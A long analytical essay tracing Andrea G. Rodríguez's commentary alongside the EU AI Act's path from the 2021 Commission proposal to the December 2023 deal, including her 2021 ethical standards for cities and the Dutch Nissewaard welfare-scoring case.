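# Andrea G. Rodríguez on the making of the EU AI Act

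## Rodríguez's work and the Commission's proposal of April 2021

Andrea G. Rodríguez is a Spanish digital policy analyst who has worked at three research institutes: the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs (CIDOB) and, in Brussels, the European Policy Centre (EPC) and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Between those dates, Rodríguez commented on EU digital policy, first from Barcelona and then from Brussels.

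According to *Andrea García Rodríguez*, her staff biography at the European Policy Centre, Rodríguez took a degree in international relations at the Complutense University of Madrid and a joint master's in security, intelligence and strategic studies from universities in Glasgow, Dublin and Prague. At CIDOB she was a project manager and the lead researcher of the Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence, a project on cities' use of AI.

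Rodríguez was at CIDOB when the Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Fuentealba Diez (2022), in *The Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence is presented in Barcelona*, dates the observatory's start to July 2021, when CIDOB took it up with the cities of Barcelona, Amsterdam and London. The European Policy Centre (EPC) listed among its activities her invitation on 6 June 2022 to a House of Lords committee on digital fraud, so she became its Lead Digital Policy Analyst at some point between July 2021 and early June 2022. Her 2021 briefing on ethical standards for cities dates from her time at CIDOB.

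The CEPS post is the latest of the three. CEPS's *Strengthening the EU transition to a Quantum Safe World* announces a task force, planned for April to November 2025, on encryption that can withstand quantum computers. It lists her as an Associate Research Fellow and one of the rapporteurs. Her CEPS biography, *Andrea G. Rodríguez*, adds that she chairs the board of a quantum technology consortium in Delft and takes part in working groups at bodies such as CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations.

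### How the EU makes a regulation

A regulation applies directly to people and companies in every member state, while a directive requires governments to pass national laws. The AI Act went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Commission drafts the text. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, and the directly elected Parliament then each work out a position, usually with long lists of amendments. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the proposal by the Parliament's researchers, stresses that the two have equal standing, so neither can pass the law alone.

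Because the positions of the Parliament and the Council almost never match, their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed sessions, known as trilogues, and settle a single text. That text becomes law only if both the Parliament and the Council adopt it. The April 2021 proposal was a draft that these two institutions could rewrite, and they later did. The Parliament first gave the file provisionally to its Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection. The Italian social democrat Brando Benifei became rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's position.

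### The four tiers

Before drafting the law, the Commission compared several ways of regulating AI, which are described in the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The options ranged from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk. Between them were separate rules for each sector and a single law with duties in proportion to risk. The Commission chose the single law, plus voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk category. It judged this the most effective way to meet the proposal's aims because it put requirements only on systems likely to endanger safety or fundamental rights, and it expected this targeting to keep compliance costs to a minimum. Most respondents to its public consultation, which drew 1,215 contributions, also favoured the risk-based approach.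 The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, gave the first version of the assessment a negative opinion and cleared a revised one only in March 2021, a month before the proposal was published.

The memorandum divides uses of AI into three levels of risk: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. Most readers soon counted four, because only some low-risk systems had transparency obligations. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal for an EU regulation on artificial intelligence* (2021), written by two lawyers at the Spanish firm, used four levels within weeks, and the Commission uses them today.

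In April 2021, the European Commission proposed banning four AI practices. The first was social scoring. Public authorities could not rate people's trustworthiness over time by their behaviour or personality if the score led to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. This ban did not cover private companies scoring people for their own purposes. The second and third bans covered subliminal manipulation and exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or people with disabilities, but only where physical or psychological harm was likely. The fourth covered police use of live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public places, with exceptions for finding victims such as missing children, averting an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and tracing suspects in sufficiently serious crimes. A member state that wanted to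 use these exceptions had to pass its own rules for them, and each use needed prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, except in an emergency. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices.

Software that ranks job applicants is a typical high-risk system. The provider could sell it only after meeting a long list of duties.

Some systems were subject only to transparency duties. Providers had to design chatbots so that people knew they were dealing with a machine, unless that was obvious. Similar duties applied to anyone who used AI to read emotions, sort people into categories from biometric data, or make deepfakes.

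The proposal imposed no new duties on providers of any other AI systems, such as spam filters. These providers could choose whether to sign up to a code of conduct.

Describing the rules as tiers is slightly misleading, because the transparency duties came on top of the high-risk duties. A program that judged job candidates by reading emotions from their faces in interviews would have fallen under both. The fines also followed the tiers only loosely. As Cuatrecasas explained, the top rate of €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover covered both prohibited practices and failures in data governance for high-risk systems. Most other breaches carried fines of up to €20 million or 4%.

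### Two routes into the high-risk category

One way the proposal classed AI systems as high-risk relied on existing product-safety law. A system was high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU law listed in Annex II, and if that law required an outside body to check the product before sale. The listed laws covered products such as medical devices, lifts, machinery and toys. An AI component in a product that the manufacturer could certify alone did not qualify this way. For cars and aircraft, the European Commission proposed only to take the new requirements into account when it next wrote rules for those sectors.

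The other route was a list in Annex III of uses that were mostly a danger to people's rights. The list covered eight areas: biometric identification; critical infrastructure such as water and electricity; education; employment; access to essential services, including public benefits and credit; law enforcement; migration and border control; and the courts. The Commission could later add uses without a new law, but only within those areas and only if they were at least as dangerous as the uses already listed.

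A system's risk level depended on the purpose its provider intended. The same ranking technique would be high-risk in a product for sorting job applicants but carry no duties in one for sorting songs.

### What the provider had to do

The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The body that uses the system is called the "user" in the 2021 text and the "deployer" in the final Act. If a city buys a finished program to decide who receives housing benefit, it is a deployer and has a few duties. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance, keep the logs and, where it controls the input data, make sure that data is relevant. If the city has a program built and runs it under its own name, it is the provider and has all the duties described below. The European Commission's proposal also treated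 a deployer that changed the purpose of a high-risk system as its provider.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants begins with a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the product. The company identifies the foreseeable risks, estimates them for both proper use and expected misuse, and adds what it learns once the software is on sale. It removes risks through design where it can and uses safeguards, warnings or training where it cannot, until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must tell customers what risk remains. It must also test the software before sale, against measures and thresholds set beforehand.

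The proposal required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Hardly any large data set meets that standard if it is read literally. The company had to check the data for gaps and for bias, such as records of past hiring that favoured men. It could process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, under safeguards where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

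The company then writes technical documentation from which an authority can judge compliance, and builds the software to log its own operation. It supplies instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, when it may cause harm, and how it performs on the groups it is meant for. It must also design the system for human oversight, so that the recruiter can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, overrule a ranking and stop the system. The last technical requirement is an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against attackers who tamper with the training data. The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures and a clear division of responsibility among its staff.

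The next step was the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. For products such as medical devices, it would be part of the outside inspection that the law already required. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, providers would do the assessment themselves. The company with the ranking software would review its own quality system and documentation, and no outsider would look at either before the sale. The European Commission defended this by saying that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop.

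The memorandum and the articles do not quite agree on biometric identification, which was meant to be the exception. The memorandum describes an assessment by a third party, but under Article 43 a provider that had applied official technical standards in full could choose to check itself.

After a successful assessment, the provider would sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. For the uses in Annex III, it would also enter the system in a public EU database. The European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. Deployers would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where the use required it.

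### Product safety and fundamental rights

Nearly all of this system comes from the EU's rules for physical goods. The legislator sets the essential requirements, standards bodies work out the technical detail, and a product that follows an official standard counts as compliant. In keeping with that model, the European Commission relied chiefly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws for the internal market, and called the proper functioning of that market the primary objective. Some governments were already considering their own AI rules, and the Commission feared that differing national rules would stop products at borders. Only the limits on police use of biometric identification rested on a different article, which covers data protection.

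Yet the same proposal was supposed to protect dignity, privacy, equal treatment and the right to a fair trial. The Commission saw no conflict. It argued that people who trust AI will use more of it, so protecting them helps the market grow. That is plausible for a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, since hospital and patient both want it to work. It is much less plausible for an employer buying software to rank applicants, or a border force buying a lie detector, because sales depend on the buyer's trust but someone else's rights are at stake.

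The proposal required sellers to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. That test makes sense for a lift, but it is unclear what an acceptable remaining risk of discrimination would be, or why the seller should judge it. The definition of a "serious incident" covered death and damage to health, property, the environment or critical infrastructure. It left out breaches of rights, although a separate article on reporting covered them. The proposal gave no right of complaint to an applicant whom the software had wrongly rejected, but the Commission expected its documentation rules to make it easier to seek redress under other laws.

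Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the law as a hybrid of the product safety and fundamental rights traditions. They argue that the combination can fail if it does not allow for the structural differences between the two. They wrote after the law was adopted, but the first draft already combined both traditions.

The proposal also mattered to anyone who wanted stricter rules, because a law that harmonises a market limits how strict national rules can be as well as how lax. Under the first recital of the European Commission's text, member states could not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the regulation expressly allowed it. The recital does not obviously prevent a city from setting conditions for the systems it buys and runs itself, since that is different from a government restricting everyone else's.

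## 2021: ethical standards for cities and the case for risk-based rules

*AI ethics in policy and action* (Rodríguez, 2021) sets out "minimal ethical standards" for any AI system a city uses. CIDOB published the briefing in November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. It was the first output of the Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence and drew on an online session in July, where representatives of a coalition of cities, Barcelona's council and UN-Habitat, the UN agency for cities, discussed the principles. The briefing mentions the AI Act only in two sentences at the end, a footnote and one bar in a chart.

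Cities were already writing AI strategies with different principles. New York's strategy named four and Barcelona's named seven, adding environmental sustainability among others. Rodríguez wanted the smallest set of principles that would still protect residents' rights and well-being. She argued that without international regulation, cities that agreed on such a set and put it into practice could influence how the rest of the world governed AI.

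### Counting principles

Rodríguez reviewed 19 documents on AI ethics from academia, NGOs, companies and public bodies, ranging from OpenAI's charter to the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. She found 19 principles in them and counted how many documents mentioned each.

| Principles | Average mention rate | Average number of documents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six | 77.19% | 14.7 of 19 | 14 to 16 |
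| Next three | 49.12% | 9.3 of 19 | 9 to 10 |
| Last ten | 26.32% | 5 of 19 | 1 to 7 |

The percentages are averages over each group. Six principles in 19 documents could produce 114 mentions, and Rodríguez found 88, or 77.19%. The charts in CIDOB (2021) show that fairness appeared in 16 documents, sustainability and safety in 15 each, and transparency, privacy and accountability in 14 each.

The count as printed justifies stopping at six principles, because the drop from 14 documents to 10 for the next principle is the largest in the ranking. It is much weaker evidence of agreement, since a mention in a company's guidelines counts as much as one in a draft law, and two documents can both mention fairness but mean different things by it. Rodríguez herself wrote that the field has no clear definition of the word. The documents are also not independent of each other. Google and DeepMind, which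 had the same parent company, each have an entry. So do the ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group and the Commission's proposal, which, according to her footnote, took its definition of fairness from that group. The proposal covers 14 of the 19 principles, more than any other document except that of the engineering body IEEE. Some of the resemblance between her standards and the Act therefore exists because the proposal was one of the documents counted.

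These results also depend on how the categories are defined. Explainability has its own bar, with nine documents, yet Rodríguez later discusses it as part of transparency. Merging the two would put transparency between 14 and 19 documents, possibly ahead of fairness. The charts also contain an error. One counts mentions by principle and the other by document, so their totals should match, but the first adds up to 166 and the second to 179. The gap of 13 is large enough to change the ranking, since solidarity and inclusion, the seventh principle, would need only five more mentions to pass transparency, privacy and accountability.

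### The five standards

Six principles qualified, but the briefing has headings for only five. Accountability has no heading, although it tied with privacy and transparency. Human oversight, which the Commission proposed to require for every high-risk system, appeared in only nine documents, too few to qualify.

Rodríguez says that a fair system must not discriminate against people because of their personal characteristics or membership of a vulnerable group. A city cannot leave this entirely to engineers, because someone first has to decide which characteristics should count. She compares that decision to philosophical debates about equality.

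The most original part of her briefing is the distinction between technical transparency and "transparency in use". Technical transparency is an outsider's ability to examine the model and see how it gets from an input to a result. Transparency in use concerns the administration around the model, such as whether residents know that the city uses it, what data goes in, and where they can complain. Her example is the public registers of algorithms that Amsterdam and Helsinki announced in 2020. A city can have one kind without the other. It might register a model that outsiders can't interpret, or use a simple points formula without telling anyone. The Commission's transparency duties for high-risk systems mostly concerned technical transparency, and providers owed them to deployers. Providers would also have made the entries in its public database, which is less useful to a resident than a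 list of the systems her own city uses.

Safety and cybersecurity cover both attacks, such as tampering with training data, and malfunctions. Rodríguez thought keeping a system secure after deployment was harder than designing it securely. On privacy, she asked cities to weigh how intrusive a tool is, anonymise data and prevent anyone from reversing the anonymisation.

Sustainability covers the energy that data centres use and the electronic waste from sensors and computers. Rodríguez calls the environmental side of AI "often overlooked", although the chart shows sustainability in 15 of 19 documents. The chart's label is cut off at a comma, so the category may have included more than the environment. Her standards go furthest beyond the Commission's proposal on this subject, because the proposal's technical requirements for high-risk systems included nothing on energy or waste. She suggests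 that cities use their buying power instead, as the City of London does when it considers a contract's environmental impact.

The standards can conflict. In Rodríguez's example, a city or company may need access to protected personal data to make its training data more representative, and so fairer. She asks for efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination in such cases but offers no rule for choosing between the standards. The European Commission did offer a rule for providers of high-risk systems. They could process sensitive data where bias checks strictly required it, and could use pseudonyms or encryption where full anonymisation would defeat the purpose. That is more permissive than Rodríguez's privacy standard, under which cities "must guarantee" anonymisation.

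### What Rodríguez wrote about the Act

The cities at the July session agreed that minimal standards would not deal with every risk. Rodríguez added that different uses need different measures to meet the same standards. She pointed to the AI Act, which identified high-risk applications and placed extra obligations on "providers and implementers". She wrote that a similar approach could help cities weigh trade-offs, reduce risks and plan their AI strategies.

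Rodríguez did not explain how a risk-based approach would help with trade-offs, but where privacy and fairness conflict, officials could use the level of risk to decide how much privacy to give up for a bias check. A city has little reason to collect data on ethnicity to check a beach crowd counter for bias, but it has a strong reason to do so for a system that scores welfare recipients, because a biased score can do far more harm. She endorsed the method but did not say whether the Commission had drawn up the right list of high-risk uses or whether the duties were strict enough.

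Her examples of high-risk uses were real-time biometric recognition and applications in health or transportation. The first example is correct but incomplete. Annex III listed both live and after-the-fact remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database. European Law Blog's *Pre-market requirements, prior authorisation and lex specialis* (2021) describes a French case of after-the-fact identification, in which police identified a man after a burglary in Lyon and he unsuccessfully challenged the system's reliability in court. But Article 5 also banned the police from using live identification in public places, with a few exceptions.

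So the same software could be a lawful high-risk product and have a prohibited use. Police would have broken the ban by scanning a shopping street for a petty shoplifter. A city museum could have used the software to recognise returning visitors without breaking the ban or needing a court's permission under the proposal, although data protection law still applied. The ban was arguably the more urgent half of the rule for Rodríguez's readers, who were city officials.

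The proposal treated specific uses of AI in health and transportation as high-risk, rather than the whole sectors. In health, it mainly covered systems regulated under medical device law, along with software that dispatches emergency services. In transport, Annex III covered safety components used to manage road traffic. Of Rodríguez's opening examples, smart traffic lights could well have qualified, but the beach monitoring in Fuengirola, which she presents as a public health measure, would have carried no new duties as long as it did not identify anyone.

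### Nissewaard under both schemes

Rodríguez writes that in summer 2021 Nissewaard, a Dutch municipality near Rotterdam, stopped using algorithmic tools that automatically allocated social assistance, because a private investigation had found the system "unreliable". But according to the developer's technical documentation, Totta Data Lab's *Technische documentatie voorspelmodel bijstandsfraude* (2020), the program estimated how likely each welfare recipient was to have broken the rules, for instance by hiding income or a partner. It did not allocate assistance. Gemeente Nissewaard's *Hoe controleren we de uitvoering van de bijstand?*, an infographic for residents, explains that the program scored everyone on benefits and that officials then chose high-scoring files to check by hand. Fewer than 2% of recipients qualified for a deeper investigation, which could include a home visit.

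Totta trained the program on the municipality's records, which included details of people's children, holidays, sanctions and contacts with the welfare office. The municipality treated those contacts as a sign of how cooperative a person was.

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, found the fault in a study commissioned by the municipality. The state secretary for social affairs, Wiersma, summarised the study in September 2021 in answers to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Kent (SP)* (2021). TNO had found that the program gave different results for the same input, and that it was hard to check whether Totta was meeting its legal obligations. The municipality had told residents that scores changed every quarter as their data changed, but that cannot explain different scores from identical data. Wiersma gave no cause. It may be the method itself, because programs of this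 type use random sampling and can produce new scores each time someone retrains them.

Rodríguez puts the case under fairness, directly after a sentence about bias in training data, but Wiersma reported no finding of discrimination. By his account, the program failed on robustness, which belongs under her safety heading, and on technical transparency, because outsiders struggled to examine it. It also failed on accountability, the one principle she gives no heading. A score that changes from run to run is unfair in the everyday sense, but not as Rodríguez defines the term.

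It is harder to tell whether the program also discriminated, partly because of the conflict she describes between privacy and fairness. The municipality removed nationality, ethnic background and religion from the files before sending them to Totta. This protected privacy but prevented Totta from directly testing whether people of one background scored higher than others. In Totta's documentation, "bias" means the risk of checking the same people repeatedly.

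Under the Commission's proposal, the system as Rodríguez described it would clearly have been high-risk, since Annex III covered software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. The real system is a slightly harder case, because Totta could have argued that its program only chose whom to investigate and that officials decided who was eligible. That argument looks weak, since the municipality said the purpose was to check whether residents were entitled to their benefits. The ban on social scoring probably would not have applied. The program used welfare records for welfare checks, so the contexts were related, and a lawyer invoking the ban would have had to show that a home visit was disproportionate to the behaviour behind the score.

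Several of the high-risk duties addressed this fault. Providers had to show through testing that their system performed consistently, and they had to keep it consistent throughout its life. Running the program twice on the same files would have been enough to reveal the fault. The documentation and logging duties would have made TNO's job easier.

However, the provider would have chosen the test and assessed the result itself. Totta tested its program by holding back a quarter of the data and checking how many of the ten people with the highest scores had broken the rules. In one comparison, the average was six. Totta called a model robust if it predicted as well on new data as on old data. A program can pass that test even if individual scores fluctuate, as long as the average stays the same. A provider with Totta's idea of robustness might have signed the declaration of conformity in good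 faith.

The municipality's paperwork had not revealed the fault either. It included technical documentation, an infographic and a data protection impact assessment, *DPIA Data analyse opsporing misbruik en fraude Participatiewet* (Buis, Schipper and Slavenburg, 2020), dated a year before the municipality stopped the program. An outsider's examination caught the fault, and on this point Rodríguez's standard of technical transparency fits the case better than the Commission's self-assessment does.

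But cities did not have to follow her standard. CIDOB (2025) classes ethical principles for local government as non-binding guidance. NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021) names three other municipalities that built risk profiles of welfare recipients. Wiersma told parliament that he had no power to make municipalities stop. He could only draw their attention to TNO's findings. The Nissewaard case supports binding rules more strongly than Rodríguez argued.

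### Uses outside the list

A law that applies duties only to listed uses gives people little protection from other uses. Rodríguez's briefing describes a system that the Swedish municipality of Norrtälje developed in 2019 to identify children at risk. The municipality decided not to use it because it might reproduce social prejudices. Annex III covered decisions about benefits and policing but did not mention child protection, so such a system could have been subject to no more duties than a spam filter. To change that, the Commission would have had to treat an investigation of a family as access to a public service, because it could add uses only within the eight existing areas.

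Civil society groups made related points that same month. Statewatch (2021) was one of 115 organisations that called for a more flexible and future-proof way of classifying risk. Human Rights Watch's *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* went further. Computer Weekly reported that the organisation thought the proposal "does not meaningfully protect" the right to social security. Annex III already listed welfare systems, so adding more uses to it would not answer that complaint.

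Rodríguez did not discuss either objection, but her argument allows a reply to the first. Her minimal standards apply to every system a city uses, and the level of risk determines only which further measures the city needs to meet them. Under these standards, Norrtälje's system would have had to be fair and open to examination regardless of what the Act's list left out. She also recommended an approach "similar" to the Act's, so a city could still put child protection in its own top tier.

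The reply depends on cities being willing to bind themselves. If a council wrote the standards into its contracts, its suppliers would have to meet them, but a family in a city that had not done this would gain nothing.

Rodríguez relied on monitoring after deployment and on residents' reports of bad performance to catch risks that nobody had foreseen. That can work when the harm is visible, such as a wrongly stopped payment. But no resident could have known about the fault in Nissewaard, where a second run would produce a different score.

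## 2022 to 2024: commentary from the EPC, the negotiations and adoption

When Rodríguez joined the European Policy Centre (EPC), the AI Act was with the Council and the Parliament, but most of her public work was on cybersecurity. The EPC lists a commentary of hers on the war in Ukraine and EU cyber policy, a paper on the EU's cybersecurity strategy that she presented at a Microsoft event, and a panel in Berlin on the EU, NATO and cybersecurity, all from May and June 2022. Her work closest to the Act is a talk and a magazine article on EU digital policy from summer 2022, and a passage about AI in a 2023 article on quantum technology.

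### Digital sovereignty, summer 2022

On 21 June 2022 Rodríguez spoke by video link in a session on digital sovereignty at EuroDIG, a yearly European forum on internet governance. In the EU, digital sovereignty usually means setting its own rules for digital technology and depending less on foreign suppliers. Her sound was poor and the live captions in EuroDIG's *Digital sovereignty* (2022) are garbled in places, but her main argument is clear. She said EU digital policy should fill gaps, especially in infrastructure such as fibre-optic and mobile networks, and build bridges between researchers and policymakers and between public authorities and companies. Digital Watch's *Digital sovereignty* (2022), a report on the session, also lists bridges between the EU and other major countries.

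Rodríguez thought the EU had done more to fill gaps than to build partnerships. She said Europe could not do everything itself and still had to decide which partners it wanted. Besides Canada and the United States, she mentioned India, Japan and South Korea.

She also warned about what governments could justify in the name of sovereignty. Under China's idea of cyber sovereignty, each state controls its own part of the internet and no other state may interfere. She called this "a very dangerous approach" and asked what safeguards would protect internet freedoms if every country had full control over what happened within its borders. Rodríguez also cited Russia's 2019 internet sovereignty law, which the government justified by the threat of foreign cyberattacks.

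None of this is a view on the AI Act, since someone who wants the EU to depend less on American cloud companies could still find the Act too strict or too lax.

The other speakers did discuss the Act. The moderator, David Frautschy of the Internet Society, asked each of them whether EU policymakers understood the risks of proposing one new regulation after another. Rodríguez had the first turn but passed it to Jaromír Novák, an adviser to the Czech industry minister, saying that she would like to build on his answer. Florence G'Sell, a law professor, used the AI Act as her example. She said it could burden small companies, but that regulators expected its guarantees to attract customers. Johannes Thumfart, a legal researcher, suggested that strict standards had worked well for European cars and machinery but might not suit digital products. His doubt applied to the Commission's whole design,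 which came from product-safety law. Novák thought legislators were missing the details. Frautschy then closed the session three minutes early, and Rodríguez never gave her answer. Digital Watch's report that speakers worried about over-regulation therefore describes the views of the other three.

On 1 July 2022 her article "Una política digital dual para la UE" ("A dual digital policy for the EU") appeared in *Política Exterior*, a Spanish foreign affairs magazine. The European Policy Centre describes it only as an article on the EU's digital policy. The word "dual" may refer to filling gaps and building bridges, the two jobs she had set out ten days earlier.

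No comment by Rodríguez on the Council's position or any later stage of the Act has been found, though she may well have made some. Her profile at TRENDS Research, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, credits her with one "insight" and one publication but doesn't give their titles. The EPC's website is also an unreliable guide to authorship, because it lists her July 2023 paper on quantum cybersecurity without an author, although the title page names her as the only one.

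### The Council's position, December 2022

The Czech government took over the Council's rotating presidency ten days after the EuroDIG session. The Responsible AI Institute's *The EU AI Act Explained* dates the Council's position to 6 December 2022.

The ministers kept the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places but widened the exceptions. They allowed police to use it to avert a serious threat to critical infrastructure. The Commission had let police search for suspects this way only for offences on the European arrest warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Council added any other offence with a maximum sentence of at least five years under each country's law. It also excluded national security and defence from the Act. It was stricter than the Commission in other areas, for instance extending the ban on social scoring to private companies.

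The Council narrowed the high-risk category. It exempted systems listed in Annex III if their output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk, and left the Commission to specify later what "purely accessory" meant. A tool that only reformats job applications should qualify, but it is harder to call the output of Nissewaard's welfare program accessory, since officials used its scores to choose which files to check. The Council also changed the list, removing police tools for detecting deepfakes and analysing crime data and adding software that prices life and health insurance.

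The Commission's draft left a gap around general-purpose AI, because a model that can write a poem, summarise a contract or rank job applicants has no single intended purpose to classify. A company that built a hiring tool on such a model would have been the provider of a high-risk system, with duties concerning training data it had never seen, while the model's developer might have had no duties.

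The Council proposed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers could use in high-risk ways. The Commission would decide which requirements in a later legal act, after a consultation and an impact assessment. A developer could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the ministers agreed this text. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that the popularity of general-purpose systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. The Council had already been discussing them for about a year by then, so the surprise was how many people were suddenly using one.

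### The Parliament's position, June 2023

Rodríguez's colleague Georg Riekeles responded to the new systems in April 2023 with an EPC commentary whose title asked whether AI that had "escaped the 'sandbox'" could still be regulated. On 14 June, the Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. By then the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache had joined Brando Benifei as rapporteur.

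The Parliament took the opposite position from the Council on biometrics and banned live remote identification in public places with no exceptions, even for police. It allowed identification from recorded footage only for law enforcement, with a court's permission and in connection with a specific serious crime. It also added bans on scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, on predicting crime by profiling people, and on emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools.

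The Parliament agreed with the Council that listed systems should not automatically count as high-risk. Its own test was whether a system posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system did not pose such a risk would have to tell the national authority, which would have three months to object. The Parliament also added to the list both software meant to influence voters and the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms. Deployers would have to assess how a high-risk system might affect people's rights before using it, and people affected by its decisions would gain the right to complain and to receive an explanation.

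The Parliament wrote duties directly into the law for developers of foundation models, as general-purpose AI models were then called. They had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources, document the model and register it in an EU database. They also had to limit energy use and waste, in line with Rodríguez's 2021 sustainability standard. If the model generated text or images, they had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used to train it.

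One article in the Parliament's text came closer still to her 2021 briefing. It asked everyone who developed or used any AI system, high-risk or not, to make their best efforts to follow six principles:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental well-being

Five of the six principles match ones she had found in enough ethics documents to include in her own list. The exception is human oversight. The structure also matches hers, with a minimum for every system and further duties for risky ones. But this is not evidence that she influenced the Parliament. The six principles come from the ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group, one of the documents she had counted. The final Act mentions the group's principles only in its recitals, which explain the law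 but impose no duties of their own.

### What Rodríguez wrote about AI in 2023

Rodríguez described the EU's record on AI in an article on quantum technology for the Catalan journal Revista IDEES. The article is undated, but its latest source is from 30 April 2023, so she probably finished it around the time the Parliament was settling its position. She wrote that experts had long pointed out what AI could do for industry, but that "the lack of a sense of urgency and awareness" had delayed action in the EU, with the result that none of the world's 30 largest AI companies was based there. She wanted the EU to avoid the same failure in quantum technology by coordinating and investing early, and by treating research and commercialisation together.

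Her model for this was the 2018 Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, in which the Commission and the member states agreed on investment goals, shared data spaces and national AI strategies. She called it the first real strategic document to set clear goals for AI in Europe. As evidence of its success, she cited a 2022 report, by which time 23 of the 27 member states had published a strategy.

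That is weak evidence, because publishing a strategy is much easier than building an industry, and by her own account Europe's position in the AI market was still poor. A lack of capital could also explain the missing AI companies at least as well as slow policymaking could. She writes in her article that European quantum start-ups struggle to find private money and often move to the United States or sell to larger companies, which she calls a recurring pattern in European technology.

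She does not mention the AI Act in the article. An investment plan suits a technology that, as she points out, was still at the prototype stage, so it does not show that she preferred coordination to regulation. Her complaint that the EU acted late was about industrial policy and is little evidence of how strictly she thought it should regulate AI products.

Her preference for coordination at EU level is clearer in her July 2023 EPC paper, *A quantum cybersecurity agenda for Europe*. Quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects most online communication, and attackers can already store encrypted data to read later. Rodríguez (2023) called for an EU plan with common goals and deadlines for moving to encryption that can resist quantum computers. She argued that smaller countries lacked the staff and money to prepare alone, and that an attack on one country would affect the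 others. She did not apply this reasoning to AI, so although it could support a common EU law on AI, the paper is not evidence of her view of the Act.

### The deal of December 2023

When the trilogue began, the Council and the Parliament disagreed sharply on police use of facial recognition. General-purpose models became the other big dispute. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers.

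Riekeles and Max von Thun published the EPC commentary "AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech" on 22 November, during this dispute. Rodríguez did not sign it, and her working at the same institute does not show that she shared their view.

In *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Evas, who took part in the drafting and negotiations, dates the political agreement to 8 December 2023. It ended a session that had started two days earlier.

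On live facial recognition, the Council got most of what it wanted. The Act kept the three exceptions in the Commission's proposal, but police may now search for suspects only in cases involving a fixed list of serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police use still requires a national law and authorisation, though in an emergency police can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours.

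Police also need authorisation to search recorded footage for a suspect, unless they are making a first identification based on facts directly linked to the crime. The burglary case in Lyon would probably have come under that exception. The Parliament won a ban on scraping faces, and narrower bans than it had sought on crime prediction and emotion recognition. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not the police or border guards.

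The high-risk category got a more detailed exemption. A listed system is not high-risk if it does not pose a significant risk and does at least one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their behaviour or economic situation. This rule would have been a serious obstacle for the company behind Nissewaard's program, which profiled welfare recipients.

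The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons and register the system, but the authority does not get the three months to object that the Parliament had wanted. This brings back the weakness of self-assessment at an earlier stage, because a provider that wrongly exempts itself also skips the tests that might have revealed a fault.

Cities gained several duties as deployers. Before using most of the high-risk systems on the list, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights. It must also register its use of the system in the EU database and tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Those people can complain to an authority and, in many cases, ask for an explanation. Most of this is what Rodríguez called "transparency in use" in 2021, when the Commission's draft had little of it. But the public can't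 see the entries for policing and migration, and cities don't have to register systems outside the high-risk category.

The Act sets two layers of binding rules for general-purpose models. Every developer must document its model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork. The most capable models are classed as posing a "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

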